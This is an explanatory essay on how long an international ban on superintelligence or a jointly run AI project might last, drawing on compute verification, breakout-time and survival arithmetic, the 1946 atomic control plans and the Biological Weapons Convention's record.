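# How long an indefinite ban on superintelligence could last, compared with a jointly run AI project

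## What is being compared, and what it means for an agreement to last

Superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would go beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans at those tasks. Many AI researchers fear that people would lose control of a superintelligent system, and some of them want governments to agree to ban building one until researchers understand the danger much better.

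Proposals for such an agreement take two main forms. In an indefinite prohibition, states ban the development of superintelligence with no expiry date, and lift the ban only if they agree that the conditions for lifting it have been met. In a sanctioned outlet, states ban development everywhere except in a programme they jointly own or supervise. Such a programme is a joint project if several states own and govern it.

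At the end of 2026, states have adopted neither an indefinite ban on superintelligence nor a jointly run AI project. The United States and China are opening a dialogue on testing methods and a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also reached an understanding on military use. But Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah reported in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

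### From a ban to a joint project

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The proposed ban is indefinite but not permanent, since it would end when these two conditions are met rather than on a set date. The statement does not specify who would certify that they have been met.

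FLI's own polling found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it to be safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on whether states could have selfish reasons to stop, reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the finding. It also says that most critics argue the idea isn't feasible. The American Enterprise Institute, for instance, warned that a country that stopped alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

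In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has good reason to be confident that it can resume without catastrophe. They think reaching that point could take decades. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours such a halt. Under the version in MIRI's *Summary* of their agenda, a laboratory could probably still train a narrow system to work on a medical problem, but it could not train a more capable general model. Governments would monitor its chips, restrict what its staff publish about more efficient methods, and steer leading researchers towards safer work.

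In one possible joint project, a dozen states, including the United States and China, would move most of their advanced AI chips into three guarded data centres. A council of member governments would appoint the director and vote on every large training run, and each member would receive a share of whatever the project produces. A laboratory outside the project would face the same restrictions as under the ban.

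The two arrangements are ends of a range. A joint project needs a ban on everyone else, because its members would have little reason to accept slow, supervised work while a private company or a rival state raced ahead. The drafters of a ban may exempt one project, perhaps for safety research, and later expand what it is allowed to do. Arrangements along the range differ in how much development the parties permit and how close they let it come to superintelligence. Barnett and Scher also describe a centralized project that falls outside this range, a "US National Project" in which the United States races to establish unilateral control over AI development. That project has one owner and no bargain with its rivals.

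### Compute, inspection and breakout

Any limit on AI development needs something officials can count. The usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that compute is only a rough guide to danger. But large training runs need specialised chips, whose supply chain is narrow enough for officials to monitor.

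Algorithmic progress, or improvement in methods, lowers the compute that a given capability requires. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, the law forbids any training run above 10^25, and better methods halve the requirement every year. Within four years, a developer could legally train an equally capable model. After ten years, doing so would take about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the limit.

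Verification means the inspections, records and intelligence that parties use to check each other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Inspectors could also re-run part of a data centre's declared work to test whether its records are accurate. Scher and Thiergart find it especially promising to cap the flow of data in and out of each small group of chips, tightly enough to keep the groups from training a model together but loosely enough for each group to answer users' questions. In 2024 they judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research before use, though physical access could often make up for missing technology. They also expected a cheating state to spread its training over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data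 centres.

A breakout is a party's move, open or secret, from permitted activity to the forbidden capability. Breakout time is how long that move takes, and it limits how long the other parties have to detect it and respond. It depends on both compute and methods. Suppose that training the forbidden model takes 10^26 operations and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A state that seizes a joint project's 100,000 chips would finish the run in 29 days, while a state with 5,000 hidden chips would need about 19 months. If methods then improved tenfold, these times would fall to three days and 58 days respectively. Preparation and failed attempts would lengthen all of these times, but more chips and better methods would still shorten them.

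### In force, obeyed and effective

How long an agreement lasts can mean how long its text stays in force, how long the parties comply with it, or how long the dangerous capability stays unbuilt, and these periods can differ by years.

Suppose forty states sign a treaty in 2030 to forbid large training runs. For five years everyone complies. In 2036 one member, call it Northland, moves several thousand chips to an undeclared warehouse and starts training. Inspectors notice gaps in its records, but the other governments are negotiating a trade deal with Northland and do not pursue the matter. By 2038 Northland has the system that the treaty was meant to prevent. No state withdraws, and in 2040 the parties hold a tenth-anniversary conference. The treaty is still in force, four years after Northland stopped complying and two years after it built the system.

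Even if nobody cheats, Northland's researchers could find methods that bring the dangerous model under the legal limit. The capability could then arrive while every party complies with the letter of the treaty. Conversely, a treaty may collapse without immediate harm because nobody yet knows how to build what it prohibited.

Two terms distinguish these cases. Dissolution is the formal end of an agreement, or the exit of a party it cannot work without. Impairment is the state of an agreement that is still in force but no longer restrains what its parties intended it to restrain. Northland's treaty was impaired from 2036 but never dissolved. Dissolution is usually public and has a clear date, while impairment may be discovered years late or never. Measuring a treaty's life from signature to withdrawal therefore tends to overstate how long it worked.

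### The arithmetic of survival

Let h be the chance that an agreement fails in any one year, given that it has survived so far. The agreement survives one year with probability 1 − h, two years with probability (1 − h) × (1 − h), and n years with probability (1 − h)^n. Its half-life, the time when the chance of survival falls to one half, is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h) years.

| Yearly chance of failure | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years | Half-life |
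|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 69 years |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 34 years |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 6.6 years |

An agreement with a 5% risk of collapsing each year has roughly a one-in-three chance of lasting two decades, though a government might well accept that yearly risk in an ordinary treaty.

The result depends heavily on which failures h includes. Suppose an agreement has a 2% yearly chance of dissolution and, separately, a 3% yearly chance of impairment. It has a 67% chance of still being in force at year 20, but a 36% chance of being both in force and working.

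The yearly risk h can also change over time. An agreement may be most fragile at the start, before inspectors have gained experience and governments have built their plans around it, or it may weaken with age as technology undermines its rules. To find its chance of surviving, multiply together (1 − h) for each year, using that year's value of h. Suppose one agreement has a 1% risk of ending in each of its first ten years and 9% a year after that, while another starts at 9% a year and drops to 1% after ten years. Both have a 35% chance of reaching year 20. The first has a 90% chance of reaching year 10, compared with 39% for the second, but only a 14% chance of reaching year 30, compared with 32% for the second.

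### Why the risk might rise or fall

The argument that a ban would erode depends on its h rising over time. States give up more as the forgone technology becomes more valuable, and Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, list the slow arrival of AI's benefits among its drawbacks. Monitoring also weakens as algorithmic progress shrinks the amount of compute that inspectors must find, and MIRI concedes that control through chips would become much less promising if the supply chain expanded before governments acted. A ban may also build up an overhang of unused chips and methods that would speed development if the restriction ended.

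The argument for an outlet is that it gives states a stake, since a member that leaves a joint project loses its share of the results and its vote over what the project does next. But the project also brings its members closer to the forbidden capability. It shortens breakout time by gathering chips in one place and training staff from many countries in the most advanced methods. An outlet could therefore make members less likely to want to leave but make a departure more likely to end in superintelligence.

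Roussel and colleagues model these incentives formally, with two states that each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The choice depends on how large a lead one state has, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and above all how bad each state believes a loss of control would be. If both believe it would be bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they believe it would be less bad, either a mutual pause or a mutual race can be stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Under some conditions, the leading state pauses while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. States are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

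This matters for h because any of those quantities could change after the agreement is signed. A frightening accident could make losing control seem worse and so make a ban more stable, whereas a lagging state that catches up could make it less stable. The model also gives some support to the idea of a stake, since a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, and sharing the results of a joint project should reduce that advantage. However, this extends the model, which only allows states to race or pause. The model identifies the conditions under which a moratorium would be stable but does not estimate how many years those conditions would hold. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with FLI, which published the Statement.

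### How long is long enough

An agreement only has to last until researchers can solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend, or at least until they can show that a particular system is safe. If an agreement has a 5% chance of failing each year, it has a 77% chance of lasting long enough if that work takes five years, and an 8% chance if it takes fifty.

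Nobody knows which of these is nearer the truth. Barnett and Scher speak of decades because they think the field barely understands the systems it builds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on superintelligence that would loosen as confidence in alignment techniques grows, but gives no date for this. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in November 2026 that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

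## The 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy

Governments argued over a similar choice in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In January the United Nations set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. The American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study what the United States should seek from the commission, and the committee passed the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory while it developed the bomb. The other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries.

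Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues took seven weeks to produce *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They argued that a ban enforced only by inspectors would collapse, and that an international body should take over the dangerous work.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection

The consultants began by trying to make inspection work. Under the scheme most people had in mind, states would promise never to build atomic bombs but could still develop atomic energy for power and research, and international inspectors would check that they kept their promise. The consultants concluded unanimously that this scheme offered "no prospect of security against atomic warfare".

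Part of the trouble was technical, because peaceful and military nuclear work are nearly identical through much of the process. Countries that want electricity and countries that want bombs both mine uranium, and both may run reactors that turn some of it into plutonium. Such a reactor is therefore not illegal in itself, so an inspector has to establish what the owner intends to do with the plutonium, and the owner may change plans later.

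The consultants put more weight on rivalry between states. Each government would watch its neighbours lawfully stockpile uranium and train engineers, and could not be sure of their intentions. Atomic bombs are especially devastating in a surprise attack, so a nervous government would have a strong motive to start a secret programme, even if it had signed the ban in good faith. The consultants thought the forces driving this rivalry were far more powerful than those behind the competition for oil. They expected this pressure from the outset, so in their view the yearly risk of failure would already be high in the treaty's first year.

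Inspection on the necessary scale would also cause friction. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates the bomb-grade form of uranium from the rest, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank as well as read meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would see industrial secrets. Some governments would obstruct or bribe them, or face accusations of doing so. The consultants thought Americans would find all this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

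The consultants also doubted that able people would become inspectors. They thought that looking for evidence of bad faith would give inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They feared that the job would attract the sort of man who had enforced America's ban on alcohol, whereas a growing industry such as air transport drew talented young people.

Atomic technology was changing quickly, so even good inspectors would soon fail to recognise a new route to a bomb if they did no development work themselves. The uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of power, which would make a copy hard to hide. But *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out that this was "not a law of nature". Inspectors trained to look for large plants might miss a compact one if somebody invented it. Similarly, an AI inspectorate that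 counts chips but employs no researchers might not notice that a laboratory has learned to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute.

Some of these arguments do not apply to every kind of ban. The scheme that the consultants rejected would have banned atomic work for weapons but left the work itself legal. A treaty against large training runs, such as MIRI favours, would ban the activity itself, so inspectors who found such a run would not need to establish its purpose. This would remove much of the difficulty of judging intentions, though some would remain if states kept big data centres for answering users' questions, because the same chips can also train models. The arguments about recruitment and knowledge apply to any agency whose only job is to enforce prohibitions.

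The consultants considered a complete prohibition of atomic energy but dismissed it in a few paragraphs. They wrote that an army of inspectors roaming the earth would "overwhelm the capacity and the endurance of men". They believed that nobody could suppress scientific curiosity without something like an inquisition, and they did not want to lose the benefits in power, research and medicine. This part of their case is the most relevant to an indefinite ban on superintelligence, but it is also the least developed, since it rests on general claims about human nature rather than an analysis of how a ban would work.

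### An authority that would own the dangerous work

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would carry out every dangerous activity itself and leave the safe ones to states and companies. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw materials, turning them into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, or building the weapon. The Authority would therefore own or lease the world's uranium and thorium supplies, and would run the mines, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It alone would do research on atomic explosives.

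States and private firms could use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and, in time, operate power stations, subject to licences and light inspection. Their reactors would use "denatured" fuel, which contains an added isotope that makes it unsuitable for bombs and is difficult to remove. The consultants estimated that the Authority would control about half of any large atomic power industry and the rest would be open to others.

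This division was meant to remove the need to judge intentions. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine breaks the law, whatever they plan to do with the ore. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a mine a "red light". A cheating state would also need a chain of illegal operations from mine to bomb, and the consultants thought an effort on that scale would be impossible to hide.

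Much of the remaining inspection would happen during other work. The Authority's geologists would survey the world for ore and notice unauthorised digging. Its engineers would visit licensed power stations to give advice and would see whether anything was wrong. The Authority could choose plant designs that were easy to audit, or leave a deposit unmined if its output would be hard to track. If it suspected a hidden plant somewhere it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let the Authority in.

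The Authority's research was meant to attract good scientists, who would join because the work was interesting, and to make them the first to learn of any new danger. This model is awkward for AI because the agency would study how to build the thing it exists to keep others from building. The consultants made a good case that inspectors need first-hand knowledge of the field, but they mostly assumed that the agency must also run the dangerous plants to get it. An inspectorate under an AI ban could employ researchers and run small experiments on training efficiency without training a frontier model, though it might find it harder to attract the best people.

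The consultants thought a scheme could succeed only if it aimed at "the next decade or two" and left room for change, and they expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move. Doubts about that line arose within two weeks of the report's publication. On 9 April, the Department of State (1946) released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project experts, including Oppenheimer, to correct public misunderstanding of denaturing. They estimated that a state would need one to three years to build a plant for removing the denaturant and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had such a plant. The safety of the "safe" activities therefore depended partly on finding hidden separation plants.

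### Plants in many countries

In 1946 all the important American plants were on American soil, and other countries had to either trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The consultants wanted the Authority's charter to keep a strategic balance by spreading its plants and stockpiles among countries.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that the Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it, and that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. The protection was that everyone would know about a seizure immediately, and other countries could respond by taking over similar plants on their own territory. The aggressor would then need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to influence a war. The Authority would keep stockpiles small and, where practical, denatured, so that no one could quickly convert them into bombs.

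The consultants thus planned for the possibility that their agreement would fail. One of their criteria was that a nation such as the United States should still be relatively secure if the scheme collapsed. Spreading the plants would do little to prevent dissolution, but would make it conspicuous and give governments time to react.

Seizing one of the plants would also let a country make a bomb sooner. Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He said that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need 12 months, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. He added that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb.

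For AI the margin could be much smaller. In the earlier example of a seized joint project, it was 29 days. The balance between countries might also protect them less. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the 1940s proposals that was written with AI in mind, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, and that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. Two rivals that both seize their local plants and build bombs may deter each other, but if they both seize data centres and resume training, they are back in the race that the agreement was supposed to end.

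### Would the Authority have spread the bomb?

A critic could object that the Authority would build atomic plants in countries that had none and train people to run them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes part of this, stating that any plan for international control would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly.

They replied that the monopoly would end anyway, and that the situation would have "changed profoundly" within five to twenty years. The United States could release its knowledge in stages, starting with the theory that other governments needed in order to judge the plan and leaving bomb design until last. Acheson's committee estimated that if a country needed five years to build a bomb, the first disclosures might save it as much as a year. Plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would be well placed if the scheme broke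 down.

The claim that the monopoly was temporary proved correct. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two science administrators who sat on Acheson's committee, had estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

But this reply compares the Authority with having no agreement at all. Compared with a ban that worked, spreading plants and skills is a disadvantage, and the consultants' only answer was that a ban would not work. Their defence of the Authority is therefore no stronger than their case against inspection. The promise that the United States would stay ahead during the transition is an even weaker argument for a lasting agreement, because it covered one country for a limited time and gave the Soviet Union a reason to distrust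 the plan.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the failure of the talks

Baruch kept most of the Authority's design but added penalties for violations. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the original plan had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate penalties. *The Baruch Plan* called for swift and certain penalties for anyone who possessed a bomb illegally, separated bomb material, seized an Authority plant, interfered with the Authority's work or ran a dangerous project without a licence.

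Baruch's plan required changing how the United Nations dealt with offenders, because the UN Charter let each of the five great powers veto a punishment. He insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", and argued that the time between a violation and a usable bomb would be too short for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working and the penalties were in place.

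Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, responded on 19 June with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy (Gromyko, 1946). Under the draft, states would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. A separate proposal covered the control of peaceful uses.

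Gromyko thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. In July he told a committee of the commission that no inspection could guarantee peace (*Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive). He said the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto there. His convention resembled the scheme the American consultants had rejected, but with less inspection.

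The two governments also disagreed about which steps should come first, and each wanted the other to take the first large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and accept international control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, before anyone had built a system to check whether the Soviet Union was making its own.

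On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the essential principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining, according to a declassified American chronology in an archive run by the nonprofit ICAAD. Gromyko had asked again that morning for an early ban. The commission's report instead put the ban inside a single treaty covering the whole system of control, according to a news story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote had little effect because such a treaty could not work without the Soviet Union. Almost two years after the commission began work, the Soviet Union was still calling a ban the most urgent task, according to United Nations records. The United States eventually proposed suspending the commission's work, with the support of most of its members.

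Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and very different expectations of an agreement. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up any hope it had of an agreement. Soviet documents suggest that Moscow had little hope either. The University of Maryland's collection of these documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

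No state ever put either plan into effect, so the episode shows that agreement was hard to reach, but not how long an Authority or a simple ban would have lasted. When the five American consultants argued that inspection would fail, no one had yet tried to inspect a national atomic industry. In the civilian bargain of 1968, states tried something close to what the consultants had warned against, national plants under international inspection. The record of that bargain is a better test of their forecast.

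### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons for governing powerful new technologies. The most hopeful is that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy when the danger seems great enough. In 1946 influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on the bomb. Officials who think mainly about national power can support such a plan, and their support may be essential.

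The other lessons are less encouraging. Supporters of a plan may back it for different reasons, some of them cynical. Secrecy and domestic politics make agreement harder, and governments tend to improvise with poor information instead of following a grand strategy. A state that tries to cooperate also risks falling behind strategically or technologically. These lessons are mostly about how governments reach an agreement, but weak or insincere support would presumably also make an agreement more fragile once it was in force.

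Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome, so they study how decision makers reasoned rather than treating the outcome as proof. They also list ways AI differs from atomic energy. Private companies lead its development, knowledge of it is widespread, and states would find it harder to verify one another's work. Its accident risks are harder to see, and people may have to act without a disaster like Hiroshima to persuade them. But Zaidi and Dafoe also write that the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other and had less sharply opposed interests than the superpowers of 1946.

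The economic difference matters most for a body modelled on the Authority. The consultants thought uranium and thorium could be managed partly because they had only "restricted commercial significance" outside atomic energy. An international owner could have taken over the mines without disturbing much of the world economy. Advanced AI chips already support a large industry, so a joint project that took ownership of all of them would have to compensate or overrule far more powerful owners. Those owners would press it to relax the rules for as long as it lasted.

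## The Biological Weapons Convention, a permanent ban without inspections

The American consultants of 1946 thought that a ban policed only by inspectors would collapse. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which governments agreed in 1972, bans biological weapons without any inspectors. It took effect on 26 March 1975 and has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty has no end date, and no member has withdrawn. But the Soviet Union, which helped to draft it and was one of its three official custodians, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member.

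### A ban on purposes

Article I obliges members never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Whether a culture of anthrax is legal therefore depends on its intended use. A laboratory may grow some to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. Having far more than vaccine testing requires could suggest a weapons purpose, but the treaty gives no figures. It also does not mention research, so a scientist may study a dangerous germ as long as the work does not amount to developing a weapon.

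A rule this broad still applies as technology changes. The negotiators finished their work just as genetic engineering was beginning, but the ban covers engineered germs without amendment because it applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production". In *Army of None* (2018), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues more generally that when states ban a weapon in advance, the successful bans concern what the weapon is for. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently but sets no maximum power.

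Fifty years of biotechnology have not made Article I obsolete, but inspectors could not check compliance with it by measuring any one thing. A limit on training compute is easier to check, because inspectors can measure whether a training run exceeded 10^25 operations, but that limit will eventually be too high as training methods improve.

Article X promises members "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, which gives them something like a stake in the treaty, though a vague one. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, points out that each state decides for itself what the article covers and what counts as complying. Some importing countries have long wanted a way to challenge exporters who refuse to sell to them, while the exporters want to keep the right to block any sale that might help someone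 build a weapon.

Article XIII makes the treaty permanent but lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons.

If one member suspects another of a violation, it can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Since 1987, members have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories, defence programmes and disease outbreaks. No international body is responsible for checking their accuracy. The convention's support unit, which members created in 2006, is tiny and does administrative work.

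### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. In 1973, a year after signing the convention, it began building Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies written for AI governance, puts Biopreparat's staff at more than 50,000. Estimates vary, partly because some cover Biopreparat alone and others include military laboratories. The programme stockpiled huge quantities of germs, including anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some of them for delivery by intercontinental missile.

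On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions the following year, but the treaty gave it no right to inspect the site.

Outsiders found the evidence hard to judge. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against germ weapons, thought in the 1980s that the meat story was plausible. After the Soviet Union broke up, he and his colleagues visited the city and interviewed families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak. Farm animals had died further along the same line. The team calculated that less than a gram of spores could have caused all the deaths.

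Western governments learned the programme's size from people who had run it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Moscow, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in detail. That year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president and formerly the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk, acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak. His government admitted that the weapons programme had existed, and he ordered an end to it.

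The violation therefore began on the first day the treaty was in force. An accident four years later made other governments suspicious, but they had no insider's account until Pasechnik defected, when the violation had lasted about fourteen and a half years. The official admission came seventeen years after the treaty took effect. The treaty remained in force and gained members throughout this time, and the parties did not dissolve it after the admission. In the terms used earlier, it was impaired from the start with respect to its most heavily armed violator, and its legal survival did not reveal this.

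Even after the admission, Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to Western visitors. The State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Why the inspection protocol failed

Members tried to add inspections after the Cold War. An expert group, VEREX, began to study possible methods in 1991, and in 1994 a special conference created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. By 2001 the group's chairman had produced a full draft. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to a random selection of them. A member could also have asked for an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

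The United States rejected the draft that July. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the draft would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Wasil and colleagues also report an American concern that inspectors might expose companies' proprietary information. Inspections thorough enough to meet the first objection would have increased that risk. Both objections could still be sound, because biological weapons work needs little space and mostly ordinary equipment. An inspector might learn a great deal about a drug company's methods and still miss a weapons laboratory in the next town. The conflict between the objections therefore doesn't show that Washington would have refused any version.

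The American refusal ended the talks because the group worked by consensus. Richard Guthrie, an independent observer who reports regularly from the convention's meetings, recalls in *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) that some delegates wanted to continue without the United States, but the consensus rule did not allow it.

Wasil and colleagues say the convention failed to detect the Soviet programme because it relied on self-reporting. Inspections would surely have made the programme harder to hide, but they might not have exposed it quickly. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq far greater powers than the protocol would have done, and Iraq still concealed its germ weapons programme from them until 1995. One of the inspectors' best leads came from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrient mixture in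 which bacteria grow, much more than its hospitals could have used.

The convention that bans chemical weapons, by comparison, has had an inspectorate since 1997. A member can request an inspection of another member at short notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Investigators exposed this, but members did not suspend Syria's rights until 2021, and Russia protected Syria with its veto in the Security Council. Inspections helped other states learn of the violation sooner, but did little to make them act.

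### The attempt to strengthen the treaty since 2022

Members did not agree to discuss verification again until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, possibly with legally binding measures. They hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but by the end of that year's last session it had agreed on about half of its report. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text at least informally, according to Guthrie in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group's final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*. A conference of all members is due to consider the results in 2027.

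Even if the group succeeds, inspections will remain some way off. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would create one body to advise members on new science and another to organise peaceful cooperation, but for verification it would set up a further working group. In August delegates were still arguing about what that group could discuss and whether its proposals could be legally binding. The report also encourages states to try voluntary transparency measures, but acknowledges that these are "not a substitute for verification".

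American policy has been unclear. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention and would develop an AI system to verify compliance. He did not explain how the system would work. At the working group's August 2026 session, the American delegation questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the section on verification.

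Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have raised objections in recent sessions. States also remained deeply divided over export controls, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Agreement on individual paragraphs is provisional, so disagreement over the last few could undo nearly all of the delegates' progress.

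The consensus rule has also blocked work at the members' annual meetings. Russia has objected to the arrangements for observers since 2022. In December 2025, the members could not agree on their rules of procedure or programme of work, so they did only what was needed to schedule the next year's meetings, according to a draft report by the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025). According to CBW Events (2025), about a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia's position.

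Members could in principle get around a veto by amending the convention. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority accepts it, but only for the states that have accepted it. A majority could therefore agree to inspect one another but would have no right to inspect the states that refused, which might be the ones that worried them most.

### Why nobody has left

The United States gave up biological weapons before the Convention existed. In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that it would destroy its stocks and confine its biological research to defence. He described the weapons' consequences as "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". American trials in the 1960s suggested that a cloud of germs could infect people over a very large area. But the weapons acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter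 its enemies. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for much weaker states to copy. The United States would therefore lose little from a ban, which might deprive its rivals of a useful weapon.

This explains American policy better than it explains the treaty's survival. The Soviet Union also had plenty of nuclear weapons, yet it expanded its biological weapons programme as the United States was closing its own. South Africa's apartheid government ran a secret programme in the 1980s while South Africa was a party to the treaty. States evidently disagreed about how useful biological weapons were, and some of those that valued them most stayed in the treaty and cheated.

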